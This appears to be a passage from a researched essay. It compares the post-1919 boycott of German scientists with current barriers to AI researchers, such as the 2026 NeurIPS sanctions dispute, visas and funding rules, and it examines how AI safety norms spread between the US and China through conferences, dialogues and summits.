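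It probably helped that the chemists had never disagreed about how to measure an atomic weight. Hönigschmid, who chaired the German commission after Ostwald, had studied under Richards, who sat on the Allied committee until his death. The two camps had also kept the same scale.

The boycott accounts for only part of the 14-year split. The war caused the split and sustained it until 1919, and the Allied ban prolonged it until 1926. For the last four years, the Germans were refusing to join the IRC and the chemists were still negotiating terms. Germany insisted that the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry change its name before it would join, and the union became the International Union of Chemistry. Holden suggests that the old name may have been unwelcome because the union had excluded Germany under it.

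The committee had dropped its German member by 1916, during the First World War, but the reunited committee did not do so in the next war. Its reports of 1940 and 1941 carry the names of Baxter, Hönigschmid, Marcel Guichard of Paris and Robert Whytlaw-Gray of Leeds, although Germany was by then at war with Britain and had defeated France. The names alone don't prove that the four were still exchanging letters.

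### Mathematics and physics

Mathematicians needed congresses more than tables, and they had held congresses for years without a union. The union they founded at Strasbourg in 1920 never had much to do. Siegmund-Schultze quotes the historian Olli Lehto's verdict that it had a "lack of mathematical substance", and takes this to mean that politics mattered more in it than practical work such as paying for publications. Germans could attend the 1928 Bologna congress even though Germany did not belong to the union. This left the union with little purpose, and its members suspended it around 1932. A new mathematical union gradually took charge of the congresses only after the Second World War.

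The physicists started later and tried to avoid the problem. According to Navarro, a group from France, Belgium, Britain, the United States and a few other countries drafted statutes in Paris in 1922 and approved them in December 1923. They planned to promote bibliographies, coordinate the fundamental units and organise conferences, but agreed informally that the union would do almost nothing until German physicists could belong.

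Germany's entry into the physics union took much longer than expected. In 1931 the American physicist Robert Millikan became the union's president and hoped to bring Germany in at a large conference in Chicago in 1933, but the Depression left too little money for it. Germany also had two physics societies, one of them for technical physics, and nobody could settle which should represent the country. Then the Nazis came to power. The organisers tried again at a conference in London and Cambridge in October 1934 and offered Niels Bohr the presidency, but he would not take it until the Germans had signed, which they never did. Henri Abraham, the union's French secretary since its founding, was still planning a conference for 1940 when the war began, and he was murdered in Auschwitz in 1943.

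Physics suffered less from this than one might expect, because physicists could also meet at the Solvay Conferences and Bohr's institute in Copenhagen. But the union's history is a warning about timing. Its founders were right that a physics union without Germany made little sense. By the time the Allies would accept the Germans, however, the German academies were refusing to join, and by the time the physicists had a workable plan, Germany had a government with no interest in internationalism.

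### The reform of 1931

The IRC was also losing its authority. Even after it lifted the ban in 1926, only its members could join the unions. German scientists went to many congresses in the late 1920s anyway, although Fox points out that their position was irregular.

The chemists went furthest toward reconciliation. In September 1930 Germany sent a large delegation to their union's assembly in Liège, one of the first cities the German army had attacked in 1914. The assembly gave the Germans a standing ovation and elected Fritz Haber, the pioneer of gas warfare, vice-president for four years. His colleagues expected him to become president later, but he died first. After fifteen years, chemists' resentment over poison gas had evidently faded, even in Belgium.

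The IRC had begun to reorganise two months earlier. In 1931 it became the International Council of Scientific Unions, a federation in which each union ran itself. The founders of 1919 had planned to review the statutes in 1931, so some reform was due in any case. But the unions had been pressing for years to be rid of the old rules, and the new structure freed them from those rules.

The change mattered because the IRC had dealt with whole countries. A French-led minority could therefore keep out every German scientist, and later the German academies could do the same by refusing to join. Once each union could set its own terms, German chemists no longer needed either group's permission. Germany still did not join every union, as astronomy and physics show, but people in each field now made the decision. The body, now called the International Science Council, still has a federal structure.

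### The decline of German

The unions worked in French and English, and Reinbothe notes that the French version of official documents was authoritative. The Polish astronomer Tadeusz Banachiewicz had belonged to the Astronomische Gesellschaft, which worked in German, but he preferred to speak French in the new astronomy union. At the 1924 anthropologists' congress in Prague, where the organisers banned German, three Czechoslovak scholars spoke English, an Argentine spoke Spanish, and everyone else spoke French.

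*The boycott against German scientists and the German language* makes the stronger claim that the boycott led to a lasting decline of German as an international language of science. This is plausible for eastern Europe, where scientists who already knew German had to switch. But the rule favoured French even more than English, and French declined as well. English became dominant largely because American science grew so much and the Nazis drove out many of the best German-speaking scientists after 1933. German physicists also still published some of the most important papers of the 1920s in German, which foreign physicists had to read.

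The same article names two later causes: the Western Allies reorganised international science again after 1945, and American scientists pursued a policy of promoting English. The Allies kept the language restrictions of 1919 when they rebuilt the international bodies, so German did not regain the official standing it had held before 1914. This is the best reason to think that the 1919 rule mattered in the long run.

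## How are researchers kept out of AI conferences today?

In 1919 the Allies could shut German scientists out of nearly all official science by writing one clause into the IRC's statutes. AI conferences have no common governing council, and NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR have no rules barring any nationality. Researchers who can't take part today are usually kept out by sanctions law that binds the organisers, a visa refusal, a funder's or employer's rule, or a boycott called by their own side. The NeurIPS dispute of March 2026 began when the organisers applied US sanctions far more widely than the law required.

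### What US law lets publishers do

US law matters most because several of the main organisers are American. The NeurIPS Foundation is a Californian non-profit, so it must obey US sanctions even when the conference meets in Sydney.

The harshest sanctions apply to people and organisations on the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list, which the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) maintains. Americans may not do business with anyone on the list. Other sanctions cover whole countries, such as Iran and Cuba.

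Publishing is partly exempt from US sanctions. In 1988 Congress stopped presidents from using the main sanctions laws to block trade in "information or informational materials", such as books and journals. OFAC read the exemption narrowly, holding that an American could import a finished Iranian paper but that helping an Iranian author finish one was a service, and so still restricted. In September 2003 it told the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an American society that publishes many leading computing journals, that the society needed a licence to edit papers from Iran.

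In 2004 OFAC reversed itself and let the IEEE go on reviewing and copy-editing papers from Iran, Iraq, Cuba, Libya and Sudan, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. But substantially rewriting a paper or co-writing it with a sanctioned party might still not be allowed, according to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). Publishers then sued, and in December 2004 OFAC issued a general licence that allowed those activities too for most authors in Iran, Cuba and Sudan, though not for their governments.

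An Iranian professor whose university is not on the SDN list can submit a paper to an American conference. Cases involving listed organisations are harder.

### The IEEE and Huawei, 2019

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on its Entity List, so exporters needed a licence to send it American technology. The IEEE told its editors that Huawei staff could no longer review papers or handle them as editors, though they could still submit papers and attend conferences. This made some legal sense, because sending a published paper abroad needs no licence, since anyone can read it, but a reviewer sees technical material before it is public.

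Zhang Haixia, an engineer at Peking University, resigned from two IEEE editorial boards in protest. The China Computer Federation (CCF), the country's main society for computer scientists, suspended cooperation with the IEEE's communications society. Within days the IEEE lifted the restriction, saying the Commerce Department had clarified the rules. *When politics invades the lab* (2026), an online commentary, cites the episode as a precedent for what happened at NeurIPS seven years later.

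### NeurIPS, 23 to 27 March 2026

The handbook for NeurIPS 2026, published on 23 March, included a clause stating that US law prevented the foundation from providing "services", including peer review, editing and publishing, to organisations under US sanctions. Baptista reported for Reuters that NeurIPS had previously refused submissions only from organisations on the SDN list. But the new clause linked to OFAC's general search tool, which also finds organisations under much lighter sanctions.

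The CCF responded on 25 March. The Chinese journalist 詹 (2026) reproduces its statement in *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!*. The CCF accused NeurIPS of politicising academic exchange and demanded that it restore every institution's equal right to submit. It called on all Chinese computer scientists to stop reviewing for NeurIPS and submitting to it, and threatened to remove NeurIPS from its catalogue of recommended conferences and journals. The threat was serious because Chinese universities use the catalogue's grades in deciding promotions and assessing performance.

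By Thursday 26 March, researchers were refusing to help NeurIPS judge papers. Caixin reported that Tu Zhaopeng, who leads a research centre at the Chinese internet company Tencent, and Chang Heng of Tencent AI Lab had declined senior roles. According to WIRED's *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*, at least six scholars publicly declined to be area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of a group of papers. One was Nan Jiang of the University of Illinois, who had done the job every year since 2020. He said the organisers owed the community an explanation of why no other major machine learning venue had such a policy. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, refused to review any papers, although the rule affected neither her employer nor people of her nationality.

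NeurIPS first replied that day, according to the chronology in *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026). It defended the rule as a legal requirement on the foundation and said it was taking legal advice. The same day, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), a government-affiliated body that brings together the country's scientific societies, published a commentary accusing NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges", as Tang (2026) quotes it in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*.

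On Friday 27 March, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) announced in its *Statement* (2026) that it would stop funding scholars to attend NeurIPS 2026 and spend the money on Chinese conferences, or on international ones that respected Chinese scholars' rights. It would no longer accept NeurIPS 2026 papers as "representative achievements" in applications for its own projects. The Chinese Association of Automation also joined the call for a boycott, according to The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026).

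NeurIPS gave way soon after CAST's announcement. In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) said it had linked to a tool covering a "significantly broader set of restrictions" than it had to follow. It blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and said it had never meant to go beyond its legal obligations. It changed the link and rewrote the rule.

NeurIPS may well have made an honest mistake, since nobody has suggested what it would gain by shutting out Huawei, a past sponsor. But the organisers were still defending the rule on Thursday, and they probably would not have dropped it on Friday without the protests. NeurIPS depends on volunteers to review its papers, and its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that it received 21,575 submissions the year before the dispute. It also depends on Chinese authors. Researchers with a Chinese academic background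 wrote roughly half of the papers at the 2025 conference, according to an analysis by *The Economist* cited in WIRED. Tsinghua University appeared on 390 of them, more than any other institution.

### Whom the rule shut out, then and now

Reports differ on which organisations the first wording covered. The Transmitter says the link led to OFAC's search tool, which covers only the Treasury's lists. WIRED says the database also included the Commerce Department's Entity List, and names Tencent among the companies affected. The difference matters because the Entity List includes large universities such as Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology, while the Treasury's lists consist mainly of companies and individuals.

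The Transmitter's account is more likely to be right. The corrected rule uses "Non-SDN", OFAC's label for its lighter lists. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) also describes a database with dozens of Chinese entities, including major telecoms firms and the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk. This fits OFAC's list of Chinese military-industrial companies. That list only bars Americans from trading the companies' shares and other securities, but NeurIPS had in effect extended the restriction to peer review.

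| US list | What it restricts | Examples | Shut out by the first wording? | Shut out now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDN list (Treasury) | Almost all dealings with Americans | Sberbank, Skoltech | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese military-industrial companies (Treasury) | Trading in their securities | Huawei, SMIC, SenseTime, Megvii | Yes | No |
| Entity List (Commerce) | Exports of US technology | Huawei, Beihang University | Probably only if also on a Treasury list | No |

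Some press coverage, including a computer-generated summary on Caixin's site, wrongly put Huawei and SenseTime on the SDN list. If they had been on it, the apology would not have helped them.

According to The Wire China, the first wording also covered the listed organisations' collaborators, so a Tsinghua professor might have had to choose between a Huawei co-author and NeurIPS.

The current rule is narrower but still excludes people by institution. NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* bars submissions from any SDN and from anyone the foundation "reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with" one. Tang counts about 873 Chinese entities on the list. Few are likely to do AI research, since the Treasury mostly uses the list against drug traffickers, militants, sanctions evaders and similar targets. The rule probably hurts Russian AI researchers more. In 2022 the US added Skoltech, a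 research university near Moscow, and Sberbank, a state-controlled bank that is also one of Russia's main AI developers. The rule excludes a Skoltech student who opposes the war in Ukraine but not a student at an unlisted university who supports it.

Even this rule may go further than the law requires. The 1988 exemption limits most sanctions on listed organisations as well as those on countries, and OFAC accepted in 2004 that ordinary peer review was not a forbidden service. But a conference also offers authors a place on the programme and a chance to win prizes, and a small foundation has good reason to fear the penalties. NeurIPS says its policy matches those of the IEEE and the Association for Computing Machinery, another large American publisher of computing research. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that the organisers could have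 disclosed in the handbook whether they had asked OFAC for a waiver. Other researchers suggested moving the foundation out of the United States.

### China's measures after the apology

Three weeks after NeurIPS apologized, The Wire China reported that CAST had kept its measures in place, much as the German academies kept up their counter-boycott after the IRC lifted its ban.

The measures were milder than many reports suggested. CAST did not forbid anyone to submit a paper or attend. Its refusal to credit NeurIPS papers applied only to its own projects, and Chinese researchers get most of their grants from other bodies, such as the National Natural Science Foundation. CAST also promised to recognise the influence of a NeurIPS paper if the relevant Chinese society had evaluated it. CAST's measures covered only the 2026 conference, so it could let them lapse without withdrawing them. The CCF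 had threatened to delist NeurIPS only if the organisers failed to correct the rule, and they corrected it within two days.

Informal pressure may have had more effect. A Chinese scientist who had been an area chair told The Wire China that many of his peers had decided not to submit because they feared a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" and damage their careers. Another researcher could not decide, partly because his co-authors worked in different regions, institutions and companies, and had different priorities. Nobody enforcing a ban could have distinguished these people from researchers who had no paper ready in May.

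Within weeks of the dispute, CAST and other national bodies had also approached the organisers of Chinese AI conferences about making them more competitive. Lijun Wu, a Chinese researcher on NeurIPS's own organising committee for 2026, wrote that scholars could not always tie their destiny to "rules formulated by others". Building a rival to NeurIPS would take years. China's best-known AI gathering, the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, is mostly a trade fair and policy forum, and none of the country's peer-reviewed conferences has a comparable international reputation.

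An earlier CCF decision suggests that it is hard to steer researchers away from a well-known venue. The CCF had downgraded the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), one of the oldest conferences in the field, from its top grade to the second. Chinese authors still sent more than 4,000 papers to the 2026 meeting, over 60 per cent of all submissions, according to Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*. The comparison is imperfect because some authors may have been preparing their papers before they heard of the downgrade, and submitting to a lower-graded conference does not make a researcher look disloyal.

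The Chinese government also restricts some travel directly. Reuters noted reports that it had stopped two executives of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, from leaving the country while regulators reviewed the company's sale to Meta. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Researchers who followed that advice could not travel to the United States to present a paper, though neither measure was about conferences.

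### Did Chinese researchers stay away?

The fortieth NeurIPS opened in Sydney on 6 December 2026, with satellite meetings in Atlanta and Paris from 9 December. Sokolov and Kogan (2026) count 7,896 main-track papers and put attendance at about 35,000 in *NeurIPS 2026*, a guide for the cloud computing company Nebius. The previous year's conference had 5,290 papers, according to Knight's *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS*, so the programme grew by about half in the year of the boycott call.

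Growth on this scale would have been very surprising if most Chinese researchers had obeyed the CCF's call, given how many papers they had written in 2025. But the totals do not separate Chinese authors from others, so a smaller number could have withdrawn. The number of accepted papers also depends on how many the organisers choose to take, and they had three venues to fill. Workshop proposals, which the organisers do not control, also rose significantly. NeurIPS (2026) received 477 and accepted 102.

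The boycott call had some effect, as the area chair's account shows, but some Chinese researchers stayed on as organisers. NeurIPS lists Yisen Wang of Peking University as a tutorial chair, and one of the chairs of its evaluations and datasets track works for Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company.

### Visas and the choice of host country

A visa officer can keep out someone whose paper the organisers have accepted. IJCAI met in Bremen, Germany, in August 2026. It accepted 541 Chinese papers, and 669 people from China registered, two more than from Germany. A Leiphone reporter at the venue saw far fewer Chinese participants than had registered. An Bo, a deputy chair of the programme committee, told the reporter this was mainly because some visa officers at the German consulate in Guangzhou had refused many applicants. No one seems to have published the number of refusals, and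 some registrants may have stayed away for other reasons.

Roudi has never been to NeurIPS, partly because it is so hard for an Iranian to get a US visa. It became harder in June 2025, when the US government suspended entry for nationals of twelve countries, including Iran, with few exceptions. This is the current restriction closest to the IRC's clause, because it excludes people by nationality, regardless of what they have done. Unlike the clause, it covers tourists and relatives as well as scientists, and people from those countries can still submit papers and go to conferences elsewhere.

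Organisers can respond by moving the conference. ICLR's organisers chose Addis Ababa for 2020, partly because African researchers had struggled to get visas for Western countries, though the pandemic forced the conference online. NeurIPS is using three cities in 2026, so authors can try more than one country, and those who cannot travel at all have an online option.

But the arrangement has gaps. NeurIPS (2026) guaranteed one place per accepted paper, for one presenter at one site. When a site filled up, NeurIPS used a randomised process that took need and preference into account, so an author could miss out on a first choice. NeurIPS (2026) advised applicants for financial help to consider travel authorisation before choosing a city, because an award for one city could not be transferred to another. Of the 102 workshops, 48 were in Sydney, 28 in Paris and 26 in Atlanta, so a researcher who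 could not enter the United States could not attend about a quarter of them in person.

Moving the conference to Sydney lets Australia decide who may enter, but US sanctions still determine whose papers the foundation may review.

### Rules from employers and funders

Funders can also discourage researchers from working with people in a rival state. In July 2026 the US National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's academic computer science, replaced case-by-case approval with a full ban on working with restricted institutions and their employees (Quaggin, 2026, *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*). The same month the Pentagon updated its list of foreign institutions it accuses of "problematic activities". The list now names 130 institutions, 88 of them Chinese, and the additions include Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong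 University (China Daily, 2026, *US urged to end research cooperation curbs*). China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of politicising research and promised "necessary measures" in response. China was still objecting in October (CNA, 2026, *China says US should stop discriminatory measures against Chinese research institutions*).

These rules govern grants rather than conferences, so a Fudan researcher can still present at NeurIPS. They mainly affect what she can present and with whom, because an American co-author might lose funding over a joint paper. Such papers were already rare. Knight found that 141 of the 5,290 papers at NeurIPS 2025, about 3 per cent, involved collaboration between American and Chinese labs, the same share as in 2024.

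A proposed rule from the White House budget office would go much further by extending the Wolf Amendment, a 2011 law that stops scientists from using NASA money for bilateral projects with China, to all federal research funding. Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), a Chinese state media report based on *Washington Post* coverage, says the rule was due to take effect in December 2026 and had attracted nearly half a million public comments. The *Post* analysed 50,000 of them and found about 88 per cent were negative.

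In 2013 NASA's Ames centre used the Wolf Amendment to turn away Chinese astronomers from a conference on planets around other stars. Several American astronomers said they would boycott it, and Frank Wolf, the congressman behind the law, objected that it did not apply to individuals. NASA then let the Chinese astronomers apply again. The IEEE in 2019 and NeurIPS in 2026 also applied restrictions more widely than they had to and retreated when researchers protested.

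Over-cautious individual researchers face no such correction. A computer science professor at a leading American public university told The Wire China that "everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side". His research is public, yet he is very careful about his dealings with colleagues in China. His department now struggles to find any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. Mengye Ren of New York University, a communications chair of NeurIPS in 2025, said people worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. No government has banned such talks, so there is no rule to protest against or for an organiser to withdraw.

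## How do safety norms and risk assessments pass between rival states?

When an American professor turns down an invitation to speak in Beijing, the audience can probably still read the professor's papers online for free. But it loses the conversation after the talk, in which people find out which results the speaker distrusts and which risks worry colleagues at home. How much exclusion harms safety norms depends on how much they spread through such conversations, and how much through papers, reports and official talks that continue regardless.

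### What each route carries

Open papers reach the most people, even during a conference ban, and they spread methods very well. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way of training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, partly to make AI systems do what people want. Developers everywhere, including in China, now use versions of this technique, mainly because it makes chatbots more useful. Ideas also spread from China. At NeurIPS in 2023, a Peking University group presented BeaverTails, a dataset that rates chatbot answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.

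Papers are less effective at spreading norms that require sacrifice. Someone in Shanghai can learn from a paper exactly how an American company tests its models for dangerous abilities, but not whether the company would hold back a model that failed.

People who move between countries carry habits and judgement that nobody writes down. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Microsoft Research Asia, which opened in Beijing in 1998. Its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. In 2015, a team at the lab invented deep residual networks, which researchers around the world adopted. Andrew Yao won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, while at Princeton. He moved to Tsinghua University in 2004 and has since become one of China's most prominent voices on AI risk.

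Governments can make commitments to each other, but their officials speak less frankly because they are there to bargain. People can be franker in a Track 2 dialogue, a meeting of experts from rival states who attend unofficially, but only a few dozen take part. Joint reports give everyone a shared list of risks and shared terms for them. Conferences reach far more working researchers than any dialogue, including students who will later build the models.

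### How a conference can spread a norm

A conference can make following a norm a condition of publication. In 2019 NeurIPS gave authors a checklist on whether others could reproduce their results, and expected but did not strictly require them to submit their code. Joelle Pineau, who led the effort, and colleagues reported that nearly three quarters of accepted papers came with code, up from about half the year before. The checklist does not explain all of the increase, because sharing code was already becoming more common and brings authors attention.

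In 2020 NeurIPS also required authors to discuss the possible harms of their work. The next year it moved this requirement into the checklist, and reviewers can now refer a paper to ethics specialists. Such rules work less well for harms than for code, because anyone can see whether the code is there, but an author can write a paragraph about misuse without thinking about it.

Rules like these apply to authors whether or not they attend in person. But they depend on authors wanting to publish at NeurIPS, so Chinese scientific bodies probably weakened the conference's influence over Chinese authors a little when they turned against it in 2026.

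Shared benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, spread norms less visibly. A team that wants others to take its results seriously has to run the test everyone else runs, so the people who choose the test also influence what counts as safe. The British government's AI Security Institute published its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. In July 2026 a Chinese government think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, invited organisations worldwide to pool their tests and benchmarks through its own initiative, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). If Western institutes stay out, AI could end up with two sets of tests, much as chemists had two tables of atomic weights in the 1920s.

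Conferences also put people in the same city. On 26 April 2025, while ICLR was meeting in Singapore, the Singaporean government brought together more than 100 researchers to discuss AI safety, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The resulting Singapore Consensus, published in May, sets priorities for research on assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them once they are in use. It also identifies areas where competitors would have an interest in sharing what they learn. The organisers could have held this meeting without ICLR, but it would have been harder to get so many people from both sides to come.

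#### What researchers have measured

These figures do not separate authors by country, so they do not show whether conference rules changed what Chinese researchers do. The nearest measure is co-authorship. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American and Chinese researchers collaborate with each other more than researchers from any other two countries do. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common foreign partner of American researchers and kept that position. But most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

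This measure leaves out 2023 and 2024, for which the data were incomplete, so it ends before the latest funding restrictions and before most safety institutes existed. It also counts a paper once for each foreign country among its authors. Most importantly, people may write a paper together because they already hold the same views, so joint papers don't show that norms passed between them. Nobody seems to have traced a norm from one country's researchers to another's in the way that Iaria and colleagues traced citations across the two camps after 1914.

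### The scientists' dialogues

The best-known Track 2 meetings on AI are the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Yao founded them in October 2023 with Zhang Ya-Qin, also of Tsinghua, Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists five meetings:

- **Oxford, 2023.** The scientists called for global action on AI safety.
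- **Beijing, 2024.** They recommended red lines that AI development should not cross.
- **Venice, 2024.** They called AI safety a "global public good".
- **Shanghai, July 2025.** They addressed misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend.
- **London, 2026.** They warned that within a year, people with few technical skills would be able to mount some cyberattacks that only states can mount now, and that biological misuse was not far behind.

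The first four descriptions follow the one-line summaries by IDAIS, which runs the dialogues. Besides naming the danger, the London scientists asked states to protect critical infrastructure, strengthen the safeguards on the most advanced models, and get better at testing them.

These statements are good evidence that some senior scientists on both sides agree about the dangers. They are weaker evidence that the dialogues produced the agreement, because the organisers choose whom to invite, researchers who think the dangers are overblown are unlikely to take part, and many of the same people come back. Yao signed the statements from Oxford, Beijing and Venice, and Geoffrey Hinton signed those from Beijing and Venice, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a list of participants.

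Other groups have started similar meetings. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation, held four dialogues between Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025 (Center for International Security and Strategy, *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In 2025 Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge launched AIR Net (2025), a research network on AI development and governance.

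The dialogues can influence governments through people involved in both. Yao, Zeng and the policy scholar Xue Lan are among the leaders of China's AI safety institute, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). This American non-profit wants an international agreement to stop the development of superhuman AI, so it has a reason to look for promising signals, but the appointments are public record. On the Western side, Bengio chairs the main international report on AI safety.

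### What did Pugwash achieve?

The obvious precedent is the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares them with the Venice dialogue. The conferences grew out of a 1955 manifesto by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein, which asked scientists to meet "not as members of this or that nation, continent or creed". Einstein, who had refused to sign the Manifesto of the 93 in 1914, signed this one days before his death. The first conference was held in 1957 in Pugwash, Canada.

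Those who believe that Pugwash mattered usually point to two treaties, the first of which is the ban on nuclear tests. In 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to tell an underground test from an earthquake. At a Pugwash meeting in London that September, American and Soviet scientists suggested placing sealed, automatic seismic stations on each other's territory. The idea reached Nikita Khrushchev within months, and in December he offered to accept three stations. The two governments still could not agree on how many inspections to allow, and the treaty of 1963 avoided the problem by leaving underground tests legal.

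The other is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. From 1964, American scientists argued at Pugwash that missile defences would only make the other side build more missiles. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, resisted the idea, telling President Johnson in 1967 that he saw nothing wrong with defending one's own people. Five years later the Soviet government signed the treaty, which severely limited such defences. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), gives much of the credit to the Soviet scientists who had accepted the American argument and pressed it in Moscow.

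Sceptics attribute the Soviet Union's acceptance of limits on missile defence to strategic interest rather than to Pugwash. By 1972 the United States had begun building its own missile defence, and the Soviet system around Moscow worked poorly. A government that expects to lose an arms race has good reason to end it, whether or not scientists advise it to. Many early accounts of Pugwash's influence came from participants. Soviet scientists also needed official permission to attend, so they may have repeated their government's position rather than questioned it.

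The two explanations are compatible. Soviet leaders may have had their own reasons to want a treaty while still needing someone to explain why giving up a defence could make them safer. If so, the meetings mattered because an argument was ready when the politicians wanted one. The boycott ended in a similar way, as Lorentz and his allies had won over most of the IRC before the Locarno treaties. Because such an argument may go unused for years, nobody can judge a Track 2 dialogue by what governments do in the following year.

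China's part in Pugwash shows how easily such ties can lapse. The physicist Zhou Peiyuan attended the first meeting, but Chinese scientists stopped coming after 1960, as China broke with the Soviet Union, and did not return until 1985. China tested its first atomic bomb in 1964, during this absence.

### What governments have agreed since 2023

In 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, invited China to a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, over the objections of politicians in his own party, including his predecessor, Liz Truss, who wrote to ask him to withdraw the invitation. Sunak replied that no serious strategy for AI could ignore the world's leading AI powers. China attended and signed the summit's declaration, but did not join a smaller agreement on testing new models before their release.

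| Date | Event | China's part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley summit | Signed, with 27 other countries and the EU | Declaration that many AI risks need international cooperation |
| May 2024 | US–Chinese talks in Geneva | Took part | No further official round for over two years |
| May 2024 | Seoul summit | Government did not sign the ministers' statement, but Zhipu AI signed the companies' one | Companies promised to publish safety frameworks |
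| November 2024 | Biden–Xi meeting | Agreed | Humans to control any decision to use nuclear weapons |
| November 2024 | Network of AI safety institutes | Not a member | Joint testing exercises |
| February 2025 | Paris summit | Signed, but the US and Britain did not | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI |
| May 2025 | Singapore Consensus | Chinese researchers took part | Shared research priorities |
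| July 2026 | UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Took part | Second session due in May 2027 |
| September 2026 | Trump–Xi summit in Washington | Agreed | AI dialogue and a channel for incidents |

Companies can accept safety norms even when their government does not sign an agreement. At the Seoul summit, Chinese ministers would not sign the ministerial statement, but Zhipu AI, one of China's leading developers, made the same commitments as OpenAI and Google. At the Paris summit, the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration, so a country can stay out of an agreement without being excluded.

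The network of AI safety institutes is the clearest case of a body without China. Its ten members, including the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan and Singapore, launched it in San Francisco in November 2024. They tested models together using Inspect and Moonshot, a Singaporean tool. The network dropped "safety" from its name at the end of 2025. China founded its own institute in June 2025, according to MIRI, and Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries have now signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, with provisional headquarters in Shanghai. This looks a little like the 1920s, except that both sides are building institutions and neither has forbidden the other's scientists to attend its meetings.

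#### The joint reports

The Bletchley summit's most useful product may be the International AI Safety Report, which the participating governments commissioned. Bengio chairs it, and experts from 30 countries, including the United States and China, contributed to the interim version of May 2024. Full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. The United Nations now also has a 40-member scientific panel, co-chaired by Bengio, which presented its first findings in July 2026. Its chairs decided against making policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

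Tanner and colleagues summarise a closed discussion in July 2026 at which participants saw views of AI risk converging across international forums, partly because of the two reports. The reports share concerns such as biosecurity, cyberattacks and job losses. This agreement still falls short of a shared understanding of risk, because both reports also find gaps in how developers measure and reduce the dangers before releasing a system.

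The strongest evidence that the reports have helped is that people have started to use their categories. In September 2026 an article from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy proposed organising the official talks around the International AI Safety Report's three types of risk: misuse, malfunction and harm to society as a whole. The Chinese institute was under no obligation to take its terms from a report that Britain had launched.

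#### The US–Chinese talks

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. By American accounts, the United States brought technical experts, while China brought diplomats who wanted to talk about export controls. The two sides did not meet again to discuss AI until 2026. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao Qian (2026), the deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, finds this gap remarkable given the pace of AI development.

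In May 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to restart the talks, with a limited stated aim. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reports that the two delegations were planning a protocol to stop "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models. The first conversation took place in September, during a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that on 26 September both governments announced a regular AI dialogue, a channel for reporting AI incidents, and another meeting in November.

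China announced an AI dialogue, while the White House called it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue. More seriously, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the incident channel, what counts as an incident, or what a government should do after a warning. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected to discuss pre-release checks on advanced models, but China's summary did not mention them.

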